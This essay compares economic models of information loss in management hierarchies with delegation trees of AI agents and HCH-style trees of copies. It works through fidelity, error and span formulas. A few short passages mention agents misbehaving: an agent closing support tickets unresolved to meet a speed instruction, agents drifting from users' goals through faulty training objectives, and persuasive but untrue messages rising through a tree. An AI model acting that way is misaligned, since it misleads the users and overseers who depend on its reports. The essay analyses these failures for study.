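A single manager who compares eight options one after another may compare the best option as many as seven times, depending on when it comes up. With q = 0.1 and a random order, the best option survives about 65% of the time. Four managers can instead start with two options each and send their winners upwards, as in a knockout tournament. The best option then has to survive only three comparisons, which it does 73% of the time (0.9³). With 1,024 options, the best one survives the knockout 35% of the time, but survives a single manager's one-by-one comparisons less than 1% of the time.

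Schulte and Grüner compared Radner's fast hierarchy with two more regular ones and found that it also makes the best decisions, and that adding levels to it improves their quality. More levels here mean more managers sharing a fixed number of options, so each option goes through fewer comparisons. This qualifies the picture of a message decaying as people pass it along. An extra level adds another chance of error, but the final decision can still be better if that level spares somebody a long series of error-prone steps. The model covers only the comparison of given options, though, and nobody in it has to explain a problem to anyone else.

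### Limited knowledge and limited vocabulary

In Williamson's firm, intentions weaken as they pass down from the top. Luis Garicano's 2000 model starts at the bottom, with workers who run into problems during production. It is impractical for anyone to learn to solve every problem, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a specialist, who passes on whatever is still unsolved. The specialist spends time listening to every question, even those they can't answer, which limits how many workers one specialist can serve.

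Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 80% of them. Listening to a question takes a tenth of a specialist's day, so one specialist can take the ten questions that 50 workers produce. If the specialist can solve three quarters of them, the firm solves 95% of all problems. The remaining 5% is two and a half questions a day from each group of 50, so an expert at the next level can serve four specialists and 200 workers. If that expert solves four fifths of the questions received, the firm solves 99%.

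Adding layers in this model raises the share of problems solved from 80% to 95% to 99%. People in each new layer know something that those below don't, and they deal only with the problems that those below could not solve. The added layers require training and time spent listening to questions. The gain depends on people recognising when they are stuck, because a worker who is confidently wrong does not ask, and the mistake never reaches anyone who could correct it. Questions in this model go up the hierarchy, the opposite direction from those in a question-answering tree.

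Even people who want to help each other may lack the words to describe a problem precisely. Garicano and Prat describe a model that they developed with Jacques Crémer in 2007, in which a salesperson uses a small shared vocabulary to describe a customer's problem to an engineer. A broad word covers many problems, so the engineer has to spend longer working out which one the customer has. The best vocabulary therefore uses precise words for common problems and broad words for rare ones.

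The simplest version has only two words for problems spread between 0 and 1. If the frequency of a problem rises in proportion to its position on that scale, the best dividing line is at about 0.61. The vague word then covers the 61% of the range where problems are rarer, and the precise word covers the 39% where they are more common. Compared with cutting the range in half, this reduces the average breadth of the word the engineer hears only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47. A much clearer message would need more words, which both people would have to learn.

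A firm also has to choose between a vocabulary that suits one department and a common one that lets departments talk to each other. In the transit example, "total cost" was a broad term from a common vocabulary.

### Duplicated work

In *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, Patacconi (2009) studied what happens when subordinates unknowingly duplicate work. When a manager divides a task among s people and spends time t coordinating them, the total work is multiplied by a factor D(s, t), which is at least 1 and falls as t increases. Everyone in the model shares the organisation's objective.

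One of Patacconi's example functions, with its free parameter set to 1, is

D(s, t) = s^(1 − t/s) for t up to s.

A manager with four subordinates who spends one unit of time on each has t = 4 and D = 1, so nobody duplicates any work. If the manager spends half as long, D = √4 = 2, and each subordinate does half of the original task rather than a quarter. When subordinates delegate in turn, the values of D multiply. If D is 1.1 at every handoff, three handoffs turn 100 hours of work into about 133.

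Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, an earlier version of the work, suggests reading 1/D as a measure of coordination at a layer. The mathematics is then very close to Williamson's, with 1/1.1 = 0.91 in place of α, but α measures fidelity while 1/D reflects duplicated work. A firm with a fidelity of 0.91 at each of three handoffs does only three quarters of what the top wanted, whereas one that duplicates work at the same rate does all of it with a third more labour.

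Patacconi concluded that senior managers should spend longer on coordination than junior ones. With a span of ten, an extra hour of planning costs one hour of wages at the top and a hundred hours two levels down, but the same proportional cut in duplication saves just as much work at either level. If only speed matters, though, coordination time should usually be the same at every level. Under a further condition on how span and coordination interact, senior managers should also have fewer direct subordinates, as in Keren and Levhari's model.

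The 2005 version includes a case in which subordinates send reports back up. For this case, Patacconi assumed that a superior can spot and ignore repeated material without extra work. Duplication among subordinates therefore doesn't give the superior more to read, but duplication that starts near the top still spreads to everyone below. Patacconi also accepted that repeating work can make a result more reliable.

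### Which causes need a conflict of interest

The table sorts the causes by whether they would disappear if everyone in the hierarchy wanted the same thing.

| Cause | Model | Needs differing interests? | Effect of adding levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled or condensed messages | Williamson | No | A smaller share of the top's intention survives |
| Shirking | Calvo and Wellisz | Yes | With surprise checks, the loss per worker stays the same |
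| Shirking by managers whose effort multiplies | Qian | Yes | Losses multiply, though perhaps less towards the top |
| Private information | McAfee and McMillan | Yes | Inefficiency changes with the length of the hierarchy |
| Delay | Keren and Levhari; Radner; Bolton and Dewatripont | No | Faster at first, then slower; the answer suffers only if facts change |
| Mistaken comparisons | Schulte and Grüner | No | Better decisions, when levels share out a fixed set of options |
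| Limited knowledge | Garicano | No | More problems solved, if higher levels know more |
| Limited vocabulary | Crémer, Garicano and Prat | No | Not modelled; each vague message leaves more to guess |
| Duplicated work | Patacconi | No | More labour for the same result |

Shared interests would remove much of the loss, because shirking, bribery and the exploitation of private information all need someone who gains from the superior's loss. Delay and duplication would remain, but they mostly waste time and money. Garbled messages, vague words and mistaken judgements can make the answer itself worse, even when everyone agrees completely about goals. It is harder to say whether these problems, as well as those of motive, would shrink if superior and subordinate were the same person, and economists of the firm had no reason to ask.

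Oddly, loss multiplies with depth most clearly in the oldest model, Williamson's. Economists who tried to derive the multiplication from self-interest either failed, as Calvo and Wellisz did, or assumed it, as Qian did. Williamson attributed the loss to garbled messages among people with the same objectives, and no later model in the table replaces that explanation with a tested account of why α should be 0.9 rather than 0.99. These models also don't separate a firm's loss due to motives from its loss due to communication, so someone who had measured α in a real company could not remove the loss due to self-interest and apply the rest to a tree of copies.

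### Ouchi's test in 215 departments

Evidence from real hierarchies suggests that the loss depends heavily on what a superior tries to pass on. William Ouchi, who studied organisations at Stanford, examined 215 departments using questionnaires from 2,363 people. He compared two ways of controlling subordinates that he and Maguire had earlier distinguished in *Organizational control two functions*. A manager personally watches how people work under behaviour control, and measures what they produce under output control.

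Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. Ouchi argued that local conditions determine how closely a manager watches people, so there was little reason to expect managers to follow the practice of the level above. Ouchi and Maguire had found that managers watch behaviour when they understand how the work leads to results and can therefore give useful instructions, and that they measure output when they need to show others evidence of performance.

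These results fit the idea that a sales figure passes through a chain of command with less loss than a way of working does. They are less useful for estimating α, because Ouchi measured whether successive levels used similar methods of control, and a department head who supervises differently from the boss may still be doing what the boss wants. The chain also had only three levels, and therefore two handoffs. A fidelity of 0.9 at each handoff would leave 0.81, which many people would also describe as relatively little loss. The study is still evidence against using one α for everything a hierarchy transmits, because the two forms of control behaved so differently in the same departments.

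### Span of control for AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI systems that delegate to each other. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework for deciding which tasks an agent should hand over, to whom, and under what supervision. It uses "span of control" to discuss both how many coordinating agents a system needs for a given number of working agents and how many agents a human expert can oversee without becoming too tired or missing too many errors.

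Tomašev and colleagues say that the best span depends on the goal, the field, the abilities of everyone involved, and the balance between cost and reliability, citing Keren and Levhari for the last point. Keren and Levhari's 1979 model doesn't fully support that point, because it weighs wages against delay and leaves out errors. It can show why an organisation in a hurry would choose different spans from one trying to save money, but not how many agents a person can check before mistakes get through.

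Tomašev and colleagues' account of long chains is closer to Williamson's concern. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. In their view, current AI agents comply with anything that does not trigger a safety rule. If one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a small misunderstanding of the original purpose can therefore pass down the chain unquestioned. They recommend building agents that stop to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a human about it. They also warn that a capable agent may overestimate what its subordinate knows and give it too little detail. Neither problem requires an agent with goals of its own. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although faulty training objectives can still lead them away from what their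 users want.

Their discussion of span includes no measurements, such as the error rate at any span or how much of an instruction survives a handoff, and it recommends no number of agents per overseer. To measure how span affects human oversight, someone would have to give people different numbers of agents to supervise, plant known errors in the agents' work, and count how many the supervisors catch.

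## What the models predict as a question tree gets deeper

In Williamson's firm, each production worker's useful work adds to that of the others. Answers don't always combine that way. Depending on the question, a missing fact may hardly matter to the root answer or may ruin it. So the economic models predict nothing about a question-answering tree until someone adds a combination rule, which specifies how the quality of a parent's answer depends on its subanswers.

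### When useful work adds up

Suppose someone asks which security flaws a large program contains. Each leaf inspects one piece of code, and every real flaw it finds is worth fixing even if the other leaves find nothing. Williamson's formula applies unchanged. A tree with d handoffs has s^d leaves, so the useful total is (αs)^d. With a span s of ten and a fidelity α of 0.9, that total still grows ninefold with each handoff.

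That total counts flaws found at the leaves. The root's answer contains only those that survive the trip back up, and He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models this return journey for trees of AI agents. N findings start at the bottom. An agent that receives b items writes a summary, and each item makes it into the summary with probability C · b^(−δ). C is the chance that an item survives when it arrives alone, and δ measures how fast that chance falls as more items compete for attention. The agents below also have to understand what their parent asked for, which happens with probability μ at each handoff. With n levels of agents, the expected number of findings in the root's answer is

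C^n · μ^(n−1) · N^(1−δ).

The tree's shape doesn't affect the last factor. A taller tree crowds each agent less, but each item must pass through more agents, and the crowding penalties multiply to the same total. For a given number of findings, adding a level can therefore only lose some of them.

The constants come from records of AI agents. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57% of the time (C = 0.571). In 1,012 annotated runs of multi-agent systems, about one instruction in sixteen went off target (μ = 0.939). Together, these values imply that two levels of agents deliver 54% of the findings that a single agent would, and three levels deliver 29%. The true losses are probably smaller, because a useless result that an agent rightly ignored counts as lost. The estimate of μ also rests largely on one software framework, but μ is close in meaning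 to Williamson's fidelity. At 0.939 per handoff, 57% of the root's intention would survive nine handoffs.

Williamson's firm takes on ten times as many workers with each new level, so the number of findings would grow too. With these constants and δ = 0.34, adding one level and ten times as many findings multiplies the root's total by 0.536 × 10^0.66, or about 2.5. Deeper trees therefore still deliver more, but the increase is much smaller than the factor of nine that Williamson's formula gives. He also proves that if each of b items has exactly a one-in-b chance of making the summary, every tree delivers exactly one finding, whatever its size or shape. This corresponds to αs = 1 in Williamson's model, below which a bigger firm gets less done.

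### When one path decides

Suppose a company wants to know whether anything in 10,000 pages of contracts forbids it to sell a subsidiary. The root splits the pages into ten bundles, each recipient does the same, and after four handoffs every leaf holds one page. Only one page contains such a clause, so the other 9,999 leaves could return nothing without changing the answer. The root gets the right answer only if the question still conveys the original concern when it reaches the leaf with the clause, and that leaf's warning gets back up.

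If each handoff preserves the information needed for the answer with probability α, the chance of a right answer after d handoffs is α^d. Fidelity is now a probability rather than a share, because a clause is either found or not. At α = 0.9, the company, with four handoffs, gets the right answer 66% of the time. Over nine handoffs, as in the ten-level tree Christiano guessed for general relativity, the figure is 39%. At α = 0.99 it is 91%, so in a tree this deep, cutting the chance of loss at each handoff from 10% to 1% turns a poor source into a fairly good one. The formula does not depend on the span.

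### When every subanswer has to be right

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) deals with a stricter kind of question, how to treat a sale for value-added tax. The question has five required parts: the product's classification, the country with jurisdiction, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller. An error in any part can make the result wrong. If each part is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of the time.

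In a tree, each part may rest on further subanswers. Let the node error, ε, be the probability that a node gives a wrong answer although everything it was told is right. A leaf is then wrong with probability e_0 = ε. A node with h levels below it is right only if all s of its subanswers are right and it makes no mistake of its own, so

e_h = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − e_(h−1))^s.

With a node error of 0.5% and a span of ten, the chance of a wrong answer is 0.5% at a leaf, 5.4% one level up, 43% two levels up and 99.6% three levels up.

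Errors build up so fast because the rule requires every node to be right, and the number of nodes grows about tenfold with each level. A tree with three handoffs has 1,111 nodes, so if each is right 99.5% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.995^1,111, or about 0.4%. For the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion people to have even odds of a right answer, each person could make no more than one mistake in about 1.6 billion answers.

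Assuming that errors are independent makes the predicted accuracy too low if errors tend to occur together. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition* points out that a wrong classification can also lead to a wrong jurisdiction, rate and exemption. If the five parts each failed 2% of the time but always on the same sales, all five would be right 98% of the time. The paper therefore uses its product formula to interpret results, not to predict them.

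The table compares the rules for a span of ten. The second column measures useful work in fully effective leaves, and the remaining columns give the chance that the root's answer is right.

| Handoffs | Work adds up, α = 0.9 | One path decides, α = 0.9 | One path decides, α = 0.99 | Every answer must be right, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 81 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
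| 3 | 729 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.004 |
| 9 | 387 million | 0.39 | 0.91 | Practically 0 |

A deeper tree does very well in the second column and very badly in the last. Real questions usually mix the rules. In the transit example, construction costs add up, so a small mistake about one station shifts the total only slightly, but a design that needs six permits is lawful only if all six are in order. Parents can also take a majority vote among children that answer the same question. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) proves that voting at every layer can either strengthen a weak signal or reduce it to chance.

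### Free labour

In Williamson's model, the firm stops adding levels because it has to pay every employee, so if labour were free, there would be no limit on the number of levels. At α = 0.9, each tenfold fall in the wage raises the optimal number of levels, n*, by about 22.

The loss at each layer does not change. At the best depth, the surviving fraction α^(n−1) is proportional to the wage. It was 0.41 in the earlier example. If labour cost a tenth as much, it would be 0.041, and the owner would make the most money by running a very large firm in which 96% of the work did not serve the owner's purpose. This is reasonable for an owner who sells whatever the other 4% produces.

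Free labour doesn't help the company with the contracts, because its chance of finding the clause is α^d, which doesn't depend on wages. In the tax question, using free labour to add levels does harm, because each level adds nodes that could make mistakes. Free labour therefore removes Williamson's reason for keeping a hierarchy shallow, but it doesn't protect the answer from the loss that depth causes. A tree could instead use its spare labour to repeat or check work, but cheap labour alone doesn't ensure that it will.

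### Smaller questions

So far the leaves have been equally good at any depth, in which case nobody would bother with a tree to answer a single hard question. People split a question because the pieces are easier. A toy model can include this. Let D be the difficulty of the root's question, and suppose that each handoff divides the difficulty by s. A leaf answers a question of difficulty x correctly with probability exp(−x), and one path decides the outcome. Then

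accuracy = α^d · exp(−D / s^d).

The table uses D = 100 and s = 10. These values are invented, and the results only illustrate how the two effects interact.

| Handoffs | Difficulty of a leaf's question | Accuracy, α = 0.9 | Accuracy, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.878 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.950 |

The first few splits turn a question that nobody can answer into questions that a leaf will probably get right. Later splits simplify questions that are already easy, while each handoff still loses as much as before. The best depth is three handoffs at α = 0.9 and four at α = 0.99.

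In this model, each tenfold increase in difficulty adds one handoff to the best depth and multiplies the best accuracy by α. At α = 0.9, the best tree for a question a million times harder (D = 100 million) would have nine handoffs. It would answer correctly only 35% of the time, but the chance of a correct answer without splitting the question would be practically zero.

The benefit disappears if every leaf has to be right. Each of the s^d leaves succeeds with probability exp(−D / s^d), so the probability that they all succeed is exp(−D / s^d)^(s^d) = exp(−D) at every depth. Cutting the question into a thousand pieces makes each piece a thousand times less difficult, but it also creates a thousand chances to fail. Splitting helps with such questions only if the risk of error falls faster than the size of the question, so that halving the work cuts the risk by more than half.

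Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, study AI agents that work through a long task in sequence and must get every step right. A language model often becomes less accurate as its context, the text it reads, fills up. A fresh agent that starts from a summary avoids that problem, but the summary may leave out something it needs. Anchan and Sen prove that if accuracy did not fall as the context filled, a single agent would do at least as well as any team, however long the task.

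Anchan and Sen's running example is an agent reconciling a ledger one transaction at a time. They assume that a fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, that a single agent fails 19% of the time by its hundredth transaction, and that each handoff adds roughly a 2% risk of failure. Under these assumptions, one agent working alone does better than a team that hands over after every transaction on ledgers of up to 21 transactions. For a ledger of 100, their formulas give a single agent a 0.002% chance of getting everything right, compared with 5% for a team that hands over after every transaction and 16% for one that hands over after every five. A team can therefore have too many handoffs as well as too few. When Anchan and Sen measured these quantities for a real language model, their formulas correctly predicted that a team with five steps per agent would beat a single agent on ledgers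 of 20, 50 and 100 transactions.

Depth can also protect the root from errors. In He's model, the root's context lasts for the whole task, so a wrong item that enters it stays there. If the root reads 10,000 findings and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, its context will contain 200 wrong items on average.

| Levels of agents | Items the root reads | Chance that none is wrong | Findings kept, relative to one agent | Product |
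|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Practically 0 | 1 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 3 | About 22 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Three levels are best here. The best number of levels rises very slowly with the number of findings, from two for a hundred findings to nine for 10¹⁶. Two of the assumptions favour depth, so the true optimum may be shallower. One is that a summary of hundreds of findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. The other is that one wrong item ruins the root's answer, which the paper calls too harsh.

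### What deep recursion can compute

A theorem in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives a stronger reason to want deep trees. The paper is about a language model that can pause, ask itself a subquestion in a fresh context, and resume when it gets the answer. The earlier context is stored in the meantime, and the reasoning that led to the subanswer is discarded. Yang, Srebro and Li ask which problems such a model can solve if no single context may be longer than about S, where S is at least the length of the input.

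| Recursion | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | At most those that a computer can solve in about S² steps |
| A fixed number of levels | Those that a computer can solve with about S units of memory |
| Unlimited | Those that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S |

A tree with a fixed number of levels can solve no more problems than a single model that keeps summarising its own notes. Deep recursion can solve more if, as complexity theorists generally believe, some problems solvable in exponential time need more memory than the summarising model has. More elaborate systems of agents and tools cannot do better than this simple recursive model within the same limits on context and depth.

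One version of the proof breaks a long computation into questions about what the computer's memory held at a given position and step. Each answer depends on what the memory held one step earlier, which becomes the next question, and so on back to the start. Each question is short because it needs only the input, a step number and a position. But the chain of questions can be as long as the computation, so the depth may be exponential in S.

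The theorem assumes that no call makes a mistake, so it describes only what an error-free tree could compute. Williamson's formula describes how errors would affect the tree. A path with a million handoffs would have at least an even chance of having no failures only if each handoff failed no more than about once in 1.4 million times. Recursion also doesn't help a model that cannot fit the relevant input into its context.

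Yang and colleagues also trained small models to work this way. One decided whether a set of logical constraints had a solution, and it could see the original puzzle at every call. It was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the model's training had included no hard puzzles. The larger models in the comparison did worse, but had no special training for the task.

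Their experiment with Go on a four-by-four board was a fairer comparison, because every model was the same size and had the same amount of training. On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced the complete search 92% of the time, against 73% and 71% for two models that worked in a single context. On longer searches than those in training, the rates were 38.5% for the recursive model and 1% and 5.6% for the other two. Recursion helped a great deal, but accuracy still fell sharply on the longer searches, perhaps partly because they were unfamiliar.

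### The formula in current use

People who write about AI agents still use Williamson's multiplication, often without mentioning Williamson. In the book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) apply it to a chain in which a user instructs a coordinating agent, which instructs a specialist, which uses a tool. If each handoff loses 3% of the user's intent, five handoffs lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%. They chose the 3% for illustration, and they leave open the question of how such losses compound along real chains of agents.

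In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, an agent is told to resolve support tickets quickly and closes them unresolved, because the instruction left out what the user cared about. They suggest giving each agent no more authority than the one before it. This limits the damage a misguided agent can do, but it does not restore the lost intent, and in a question-answering tree the damage is mostly a wrong answer.

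The same arithmetic can be made to fit almost any success rate by choosing the accuracy per step afterwards. *Less Is More* (2026) tested an AI agent that took an average of 4.8 steps to answer questions about computer code, and calculated that 90% accuracy per step would give roughly 59% success. The agent succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 58% for an approach without an agent. Assuming 75% accuracy per step would reproduce the 25%, but the paper acknowledges that its experiments did not isolate compounding errors as the cause.

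### Four premises

The prediction that quality falls as α^d rests on four premises:

1. Every layer loses something.
2. The losses multiply.
3. Nothing makes up for them.
4. α is the same at every depth and for every task.

A layer need not lose any information if the message is exact. The question "Is 7,919 prime?" reaches the next node intact, and so does the answer on its way back. A tree that used only such questions could have a fidelity of 1, and the only errors would be the nodes' own mistakes. Most questions are less exact, and their text may not convey what the sender meant even if a computer copies it perfectly. Whether a recipient identical to the sender would understand it better is a separate question.

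Losses do not multiply if they overlap. Suppose every node leaves out dates, and dates make up a tenth of what matters. The first node removes them and the other eight remove nothing more, so 90% survives nine handoffs, compared with 39% if the losses multiplied. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow in direct proportion to the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call this illogical, since a layer can only garble what is still intact. The disagreement matters little when losses are small. At 3% per handoff, five handoffs lose 15% if losses add and 14.1% if they multiply.

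A more serious possibility is that later levels compensate for earlier errors. In Marris and Mueller's model, effective monitoring can shrink errors from one level to the next, and organisations can then grow forever without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because, they argue, a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. That is true of copying, but a node can also look at the facts. For example, someone who is asked for the maintenance cost of a tram line that isn't in the design can report that the question is mistaken. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which derives the α^d formula for chains of AI agents under attack, also allows that later agents can partly make up for earlier errors. Voting and checking are deliberate ways to compensate for errors.

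A constant α could be wrong in either direction. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that long runs go wrong more often than a constant error rate would predict, possibly because agents seldom notice and undo early mistakes. Much of that evidence concerns agents that keep their whole history. A node in a tree starts afresh and receives only what its parent and children pass to it, so the effect may be weaker in trees.

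Questions near the bottom of a tree also tend to be narrower and easier to pass on. "What did steel cost last year?" leaves less to interpret than "Which design is better?" If the top three handoffs each lose 10% and the six below them each lose 1%, 69% survives, compared with 39% if all nine lose 10%. An α measured over one or two handoffs could therefore make a deep tree look much better or much worse than it is.

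## Whether copies of one person escape the loss

Copies of one person have nothing to compete over, so a tree made of them might avoid much of what goes wrong in firms. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, made this case in comments on John Wentworth's post *Rant on Problem Factorization*. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expected HCH and similar schemes to fail in the ways human institutions do. Wei Dai replied that, unlike those institutions, HCH has practically unlimited labour for coordination and members who share the same values, and that these differences might matter a great deal.

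Wei Dai's argument came from the economics of the firm. Economists explain inefficiencies by assuming that people have different interests. Wei Dai argued that if they assumed shared interests instead, most of the inefficiencies would vanish from their models, and they would struggle to explain why large hierarchical firms exist when everyone could work as an independent contractor. Wei Dai was "pretty skeptical" about HCH for other reasons and allowed that the economists might be wrong. The claim was only that the failures of human institutions are weak evidence about a tree of copies.

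Wei Dai's description fits only part of the field. In a passage that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote, Williamson wrote that control loss will exist even if subordinates' objectives are "perfectly consonant" with those of their superiors, and all the more if they are not. Several later models, such as those of delay and duplicated work, also assume no conflict of objectives.

### Organisations whose members mostly agree

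Wentworth replied from experience that most people in real bureaucracies mean well, yet the bureaucracies still work badly. Some, such as government intelligence agencies, exist to inform the person at the top, much as HCH does, but Wentworth had not found these any better. Wentworth had also worked at start-ups of about twenty people, where employees seldom tried to take credit for others' work but there were still plenty of coordination problems.

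These are one person's impressions, and they don't cleanly separate the causes, because well-meaning colleagues still have their own careers. Wentworth conceded that people claim credit by reflex even in friendly organisations. A copy of a person would have the same reflex, so it might play down evidence against its own answer, or blame a subanswer when something goes wrong, even if it gained nothing by doing so.

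Wentworth's main explanation was that good ways of splitting problems are scarce. In the transit example, one copy estimates construction costs and another estimates disruption. Digging a tunnel from the street is cheaper than boring it from below, but it closes the street for longer. If the first copy assumes digging and the second assumes boring, their estimates are for two different projects. Neither copy has made a mistake, and both want what the root wants. The problem was split badly, and copying a person who cannot find a better split does not help them find one.

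Wentworth also described how bad answers could spread without bad intentions. Someone deep in the tree returns an urgent message for the root, backed by a persuasive argument. Each node above passes on what it finds most convincing, so in a very large tree the messages that reach the top may be those best at convincing people, whether or not they are true. Copies could be especially vulnerable, since an argument that fools one of them will probably fool the next. Wentworth thought that copies of himself would watch for this, but wasn't confident. He added that most people probably believe an organisation made up of their own copies would work unusually well, and that most of them are probably wrong.

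### Prices among people who trust each other

Ben Pace, who works on the Lightcone team, gave two examples of information problems among people with very similar goals. Early in the covid pandemic, Pace's group house spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. The housemates then replaced the rules with a tax. They could each do as they liked, but had to add up the risk in microcovids (one microcovid is a one-in-a-million chance of catching covid) and pay the house a dollar for each. They based the price on the harm an infection would do to everyone living there. The housemates trusted each other to report honestly before and after the change, but the tax saved a great deal of negotiation.

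The other example came from work at Lightcone, where someone who wants a colleague to stay late or move desks often agrees a price with them. Pace had sometimes felt sure that a request was worth making, then heard a much higher price than expected and learned of a drawback the colleague had not mentioned. Pace said that it takes detailed work to find out how much of a burden something is to another person, and a price conveys the result in one number.

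Wei Dai accepted this, but pointed out that people with differing interests also distort prices, and that detailed work need not be a problem for a tree with free labour. He asked why shared values and unlimited free labour would still not be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations. Nobody in the exchange settled the question, though Wentworth came closest in a separate discussion of HCH. Wentworth argued that someone who knows too little about a field to tell an expert from a convincing fraud also knows too little to choose a person who can, so hiring more people doesn't help. More generally, however long a copy works on the question it received, it may still not know what its parent left out.

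### A person who forgets everything each night

Suppose a person loses each day's memories overnight. Every morning they wake with the same skills, values and old memories, and find a notebook with instructions from the previous day's self. A long project then passes through a chain of people who are identical when they wake. The nodes of an HCH tree are in much the same position, since each starts fresh and learns about the task only from messages.

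Rival goals would almost disappear among copies of one person. A person gains nothing by hiding a mistake from tomorrow's self, and today's self and tomorrow's cannot compete for a promotion. Some conflict might remain, because today's self could leave the dull work for tomorrow's.

Shared memories would reduce differences in vocabulary. "Same trouble as in Leeds" is a complete explanation to someone who remembers Leeds. But the person also learns things after the memory loss begins. If they spend Tuesday reading accounts and sorting suppliers into "safe" and "risky", Wednesday's self will understand both words but won't know the criteria Tuesday's self used.

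Copies of one person would still lack each other's context. Suppose a person compares suppliers on Monday and writes, "Order from B, the cheapest." The note omits that B's price holds only until the end of June, because the order was due in June anyway. On Tuesday the project slips to August, and the person, with only the note to go on, orders from B at full price. Monday's self would have seen the problem at once, but Tuesday's self, though equally intelligent and with the same goal, has no reason to suspect that the note left anything out.

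Longer notes would help, but they take time to write and to read. If each day adds notes that take half an hour to read, by the seventeenth morning reading them all takes eight hours, which leaves no time for work. The person has to condense the notes and must guess what later selves will need. In Williamson's account, the head of a growing firm faces the same limit.

Slips would remain too, such as writing 15 for 50. People of equal ability also judge the same thing differently from one occasion to the next. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), which compares ways of screening projects, gives the chance that two equally able reviewers disagree about a good project as 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance that each approves it. At p = 0.8, they disagree about 32% of good projects. The formula assumes their errors are independent, but copies may often make the same mistake, which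 matters for voting.

The forgetful person is worse off than a tree in one respect, because they cannot question yesterday's self. A parent who gets a strange answer can send a clearer question, but only if they notice that the answer is strange, and "order from B" looks sensible.

### What copying does to fidelity

Replacing a firm's staff with copies of one person should therefore raise the fidelity α, but not to 1. The gain depends on how much of the loss came from rival goals and differences in vocabulary, and nobody has measured that share. The table starts from an illustrative α of 0.9.

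| Share of the loss that copying removes | New α | Intention surviving nine handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 39% |
| A quarter | 0.925 | 50% |
| Half | 0.95 | 63% |
| Nine tenths | 0.99 | 91% |

A ten-level tree might work fairly well if Wei Dai is right that most of the loss comes from differing interests, but if Wentworth is right, it would do only a little better than a firm with the same number of levels.

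The table also assumes that nothing else changes. Colleagues in a firm remember last year's project, know what the boss worries about, and can ask each other quick questions. A fresh copy has only its old memories and the message. A tree could therefore lose less to rivalry than a firm does but more to missing context, and its α could be lower than the firm's.

### Errors that stop growing

Even a high α leaves a loss that multiplies with depth. Shared background might prevent this if a copy could recognise a garbled message and put it right. Marris and Mueller's 1980 model, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn report it, makes it possible to examine the idea. It treats a message as a number that changes at each handoff. In slightly simplified notation,

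x_k = b · x_(k−1) + u_k,

where x_k is the message after k handoffs, u_k is a random error, and b measures how closely each new version follows the one before. Marris and Mueller argued that effective monitoring could make b less than 1.

Applying the equation d times gives

x_d = b^d · x_0 + (u_d + b · u_(d−1) + … + b^(d−1) · u_1).

The first term is what remains of the original message, and the bracket contains the accumulated errors. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the bracket has variance

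σ² · (1 + b² + b⁴ + … + b^(2(d−1))).

When b = 1, this equals d · σ² and grows in proportion to the number of handoffs. When b is below 1, it never exceeds σ² / (1 − b²), however long the chain is.

Suppose x is how far a department's budget is above its usual level, in millions. Head office wants the department to spend 20 million more than usual, and each handoff adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 million.

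| | b = 1 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase that arrives after 9 handoffs | 20 | 7.7 |
| Standard deviation around that average | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Average increase that arrives after 100 handoffs | 20 | Practically 0 |
| Standard deviation around that average | 10 | 2.3 |

With b = 0.9, each recipient moves the figure a tenth of the way back towards the usual budget. This shrinks earlier errors and the intended increase in the same proportion. After a hundred handoffs, the department receives a figure close to its usual budget, with a small random error and almost none of the increase head office wanted.

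When b is below 1, each version lies closer to zero, on average, than the one before, where zero is the usual budget. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that this would make a copy more faithful than its original, but it does not. They are still right to doubt that monitoring would let organisations grow forever without losing efficiency. The errors stay within limits, but the original message fades as b^d, just as Williamson's surviving intention shrinks as α^d.

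Their other objection is that a layer can garble only what is still intact. This holds for a list of instructions that are each either intact or lost. But a number that is already wrong can become more wrong, so with b = 1 the variance of the error does grow in proportion to the length of the chain.

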